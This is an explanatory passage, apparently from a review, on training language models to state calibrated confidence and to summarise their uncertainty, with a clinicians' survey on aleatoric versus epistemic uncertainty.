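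Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of training examples can become wrong during training, because whether "I don't know" is the right thing to say depends on what the model knows, which changes. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Text can also convey confidence implicitly, through plentiful detail or a claim of expertise. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes a method called LACIE that considers these implicit signs as well as hedges. LACIE trains a model with a simulated listener that accepts or rejects its answers.

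Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained for accuracy instead of faithfulness. Their model states a confidence *p* after its answer. It receives a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.27, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

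This training reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The share of wrong answers in which it stated more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 89 to 4 per cent. The model's internal representations barely changed, which fits the idea that they already contained the signal before training.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker in its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57 per cent. Together, the marker and a classifier based on the model's activations flagged 88 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 15 per cent before training.

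A program can use either signal to decide when to search for documents. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers over five sets of 500 questions.

| Method | Questions with a search (%) | Exactly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 25.9 |
| Always search | 100 | 28.4 |
| Search when the trained model's confidence is low | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| Search when the trained model flags a step | 61.4 | 40.9 |

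Training the model changed its answers as well as its signals, so the gain doesn't come from better-timed searches alone. But always searching lowered accuracy on two of the five sets, so searching selectively could help. These results support using numbers and simple markers as signals for software, but they don't show that either helps a person.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation that names several answers is harder to score than a percentage. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for scoring such explanations. It starts from the question "What is the main city of France?", which a model might usually answer with Paris but sometimes with Toulouse or Marseille. An ideal summary would name all three and indicate how likely each is.

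They define an ideal summary *S* through mutual information. Let *A* be a set of answers sampled from the model and *B* its next answer. The summary is ideal if

I(*S*; *B*) = I(*A*; *B*)

so that it is as informative about the next answer as the whole set of samples. Their metric, SelfReflect, estimates how far a summary falls short:

1. The model answers the question 50 times, and it separately produces a summary.
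2. The model gives a new answer, and the test hides one word of it.
3. A second language model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. The score is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over the hidden words, 50 new answers and 1,000 questions. Lower is better.

If the summary mentions only Paris, the judge will put almost all of its probability on "Paris" as the hidden word. After reading the samples, it will put some on Toulouse and Marseille, and the difference between the two predictions worsens the score.

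Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues tested the metric on summaries of known quality. It scored good summaries higher than ones that left out some possibilities and details in 94 per cent of cases, while a language model's ratings did so in 48 per cent. The metric was less sensitive to relative likelihood, scoring summaries that conveyed it ("most likely Paris, but possibly Toulouse") higher than ones that did not ("Paris or Toulouse") in 74 per cent of cases. When people compared summaries, the metric matched their majority choice almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.69 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

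They then tested whether 20 models could summarise their own answers. The table gives four examples, with scores in thousandths.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Reasoning, then a list of possibilities | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (a reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 90 |

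Models often scored worse when asked to list possible answers than when they gave a single answer. On 36 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5 72B listed several options even though its sampled answers all agreed. The alternatives were plausible, but the model would hardly ever have given them as its answer. Summarising 20 sampled answers improved the score for 19 of the 20 models, but it took about three times as long as an ordinary answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better in a single pass.

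Samples also made the summaries more useful. On one question set, 76 per cent of the summaries included the true answer, compared with 71 per cent of single answers. But a summary that names more options is more likely to include the true answer, and a list of all 50 samples would probably get an excellent SelfReflect score but be useless to a reader. The researchers therefore recommend also reporting the length of summaries.

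SelfReflect tests only one of the three parts of a good explanation. It checks whether the summary names the right competing answers, but not whether it gives the right reason for the doubt or identifies what would resolve it. The two agents at the start of this section could produce the same spread of dates, and a summary that listed those dates without a reason would match both agents' answers.

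### Do people need the distinction?

People mark the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary speech. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) contrasts "I am 90% sure", which suits epistemic uncertainty, with "there is a 90% chance", which suits aleatoric uncertainty, although the number is the same in both. ERIM's *Two Faces of Subjective Uncertainty*, the abstract of a talk on such studies, describes the distinction as intuitive.

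An agent can show which kind of uncertainty it means without writing a longer answer. "I'm 90 per cent sure the film opened on 16 November" implies that the user could check the date, while "there's a 90 per cent chance of rain in Tbilisi" doesn't suggest that anyone could look up the answer. Current training methods can blur this distinction. The model trained by Eikema and colleagues writes that it is "very likely" that Woody Allen directed a certain film, which describes a settled fact as if it were a matter of chance. Neither phrasing suits an unclear request, for which Yona and colleagues suggest wording such as "It depends on what you meant", in contrast to "I do not recall".

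LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe medicines whether the source of an agent's uncertainty matters to them. Without using the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic", the survey described two cases that an agent had passed to a clinician. The aleatoric case was inherently ambiguous, because evidence supported several treatments and none was clearly better. In the epistemic case, the agent had seen too few similar patients. About 60 per cent of respondents thought the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches, 10 per cent saw minor differences and 23 per cent would handle them the same way.

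| What the clinician wants to see | Aleatoric case (%) | Epistemic case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of competing options | 71.0 | 36.9 |
| The clinical data, with no recommendation | 15.3 | 46.9 |

Both shifts were statistically significant. LaRocco and colleagues had predicted them, reasoning that clinicians tend to defer to a recommendation even when it is wrong, so an agent should not give one without a sound basis. But abstention didn't get a majority even in the epistemic case, and more than a third of respondents still wanted to see the options, so a system that always hid them would disappoint many users.

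Stated confidence also affected whom the respondents blamed. In a scenario where a clinician had agreed with the agent's prescription and the patient was harmed, respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible when the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. The difference was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The survey is good evidence that these professionals want to know why an agent is unsure. It is weaker evidence about how an agent should behave, because it recorded preferences and didn't test whether either display leads to better prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. The survey also gave them the cause of the uncertainty, which a real agent would have to work out. The respondents understood the cases without the technical terms, so an agent can convey the difference in plain words.

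### When "aleatoric" means "hedged"

The technical terms can mislead even specialists. Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer an epistemic error if the model's stated confidence is above 0.5, and an aleatoric error otherwise. They also wrote a prompt for another language model to grade errors by the tone of the reasoning, ignoring the stated number. Under this prompt, confident errors count as epistemic and hedged errors as aleatoric.

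In one example from Guo and colleagues, a model is asked when Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital. Its response expresses uncertainty about whether the town was ever the capital, then gives 1704 with a confidence of 0.05. The dataset's answer is 1534. They count this as an aleatoric error because the response expressed doubt. By the textbook definition it is epistemic, because the date is a matter of record and the model lacks that information. Yona and colleagues, writing in the same year, use "epistemic" for this kind of missing knowledge.

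Guo and colleagues report that their training reduced the share of epistemic errors from 92.4 to 34.9 per cent and raised the aleatoric share from 7.6 to 65.1 per cent. These figures match the shares of wrong answers given with confidence above and below 0.5, so they show a large and useful drop in overconfidence, but not that missing facts now cause fewer of the errors. A developer who took "aleatoric" to mean "irreducible" would conclude that 65 per cent of the errors couldn't be prevented, and might turn off the search tool for low-confidence questions, where Guo and colleagues' own system relies on it.
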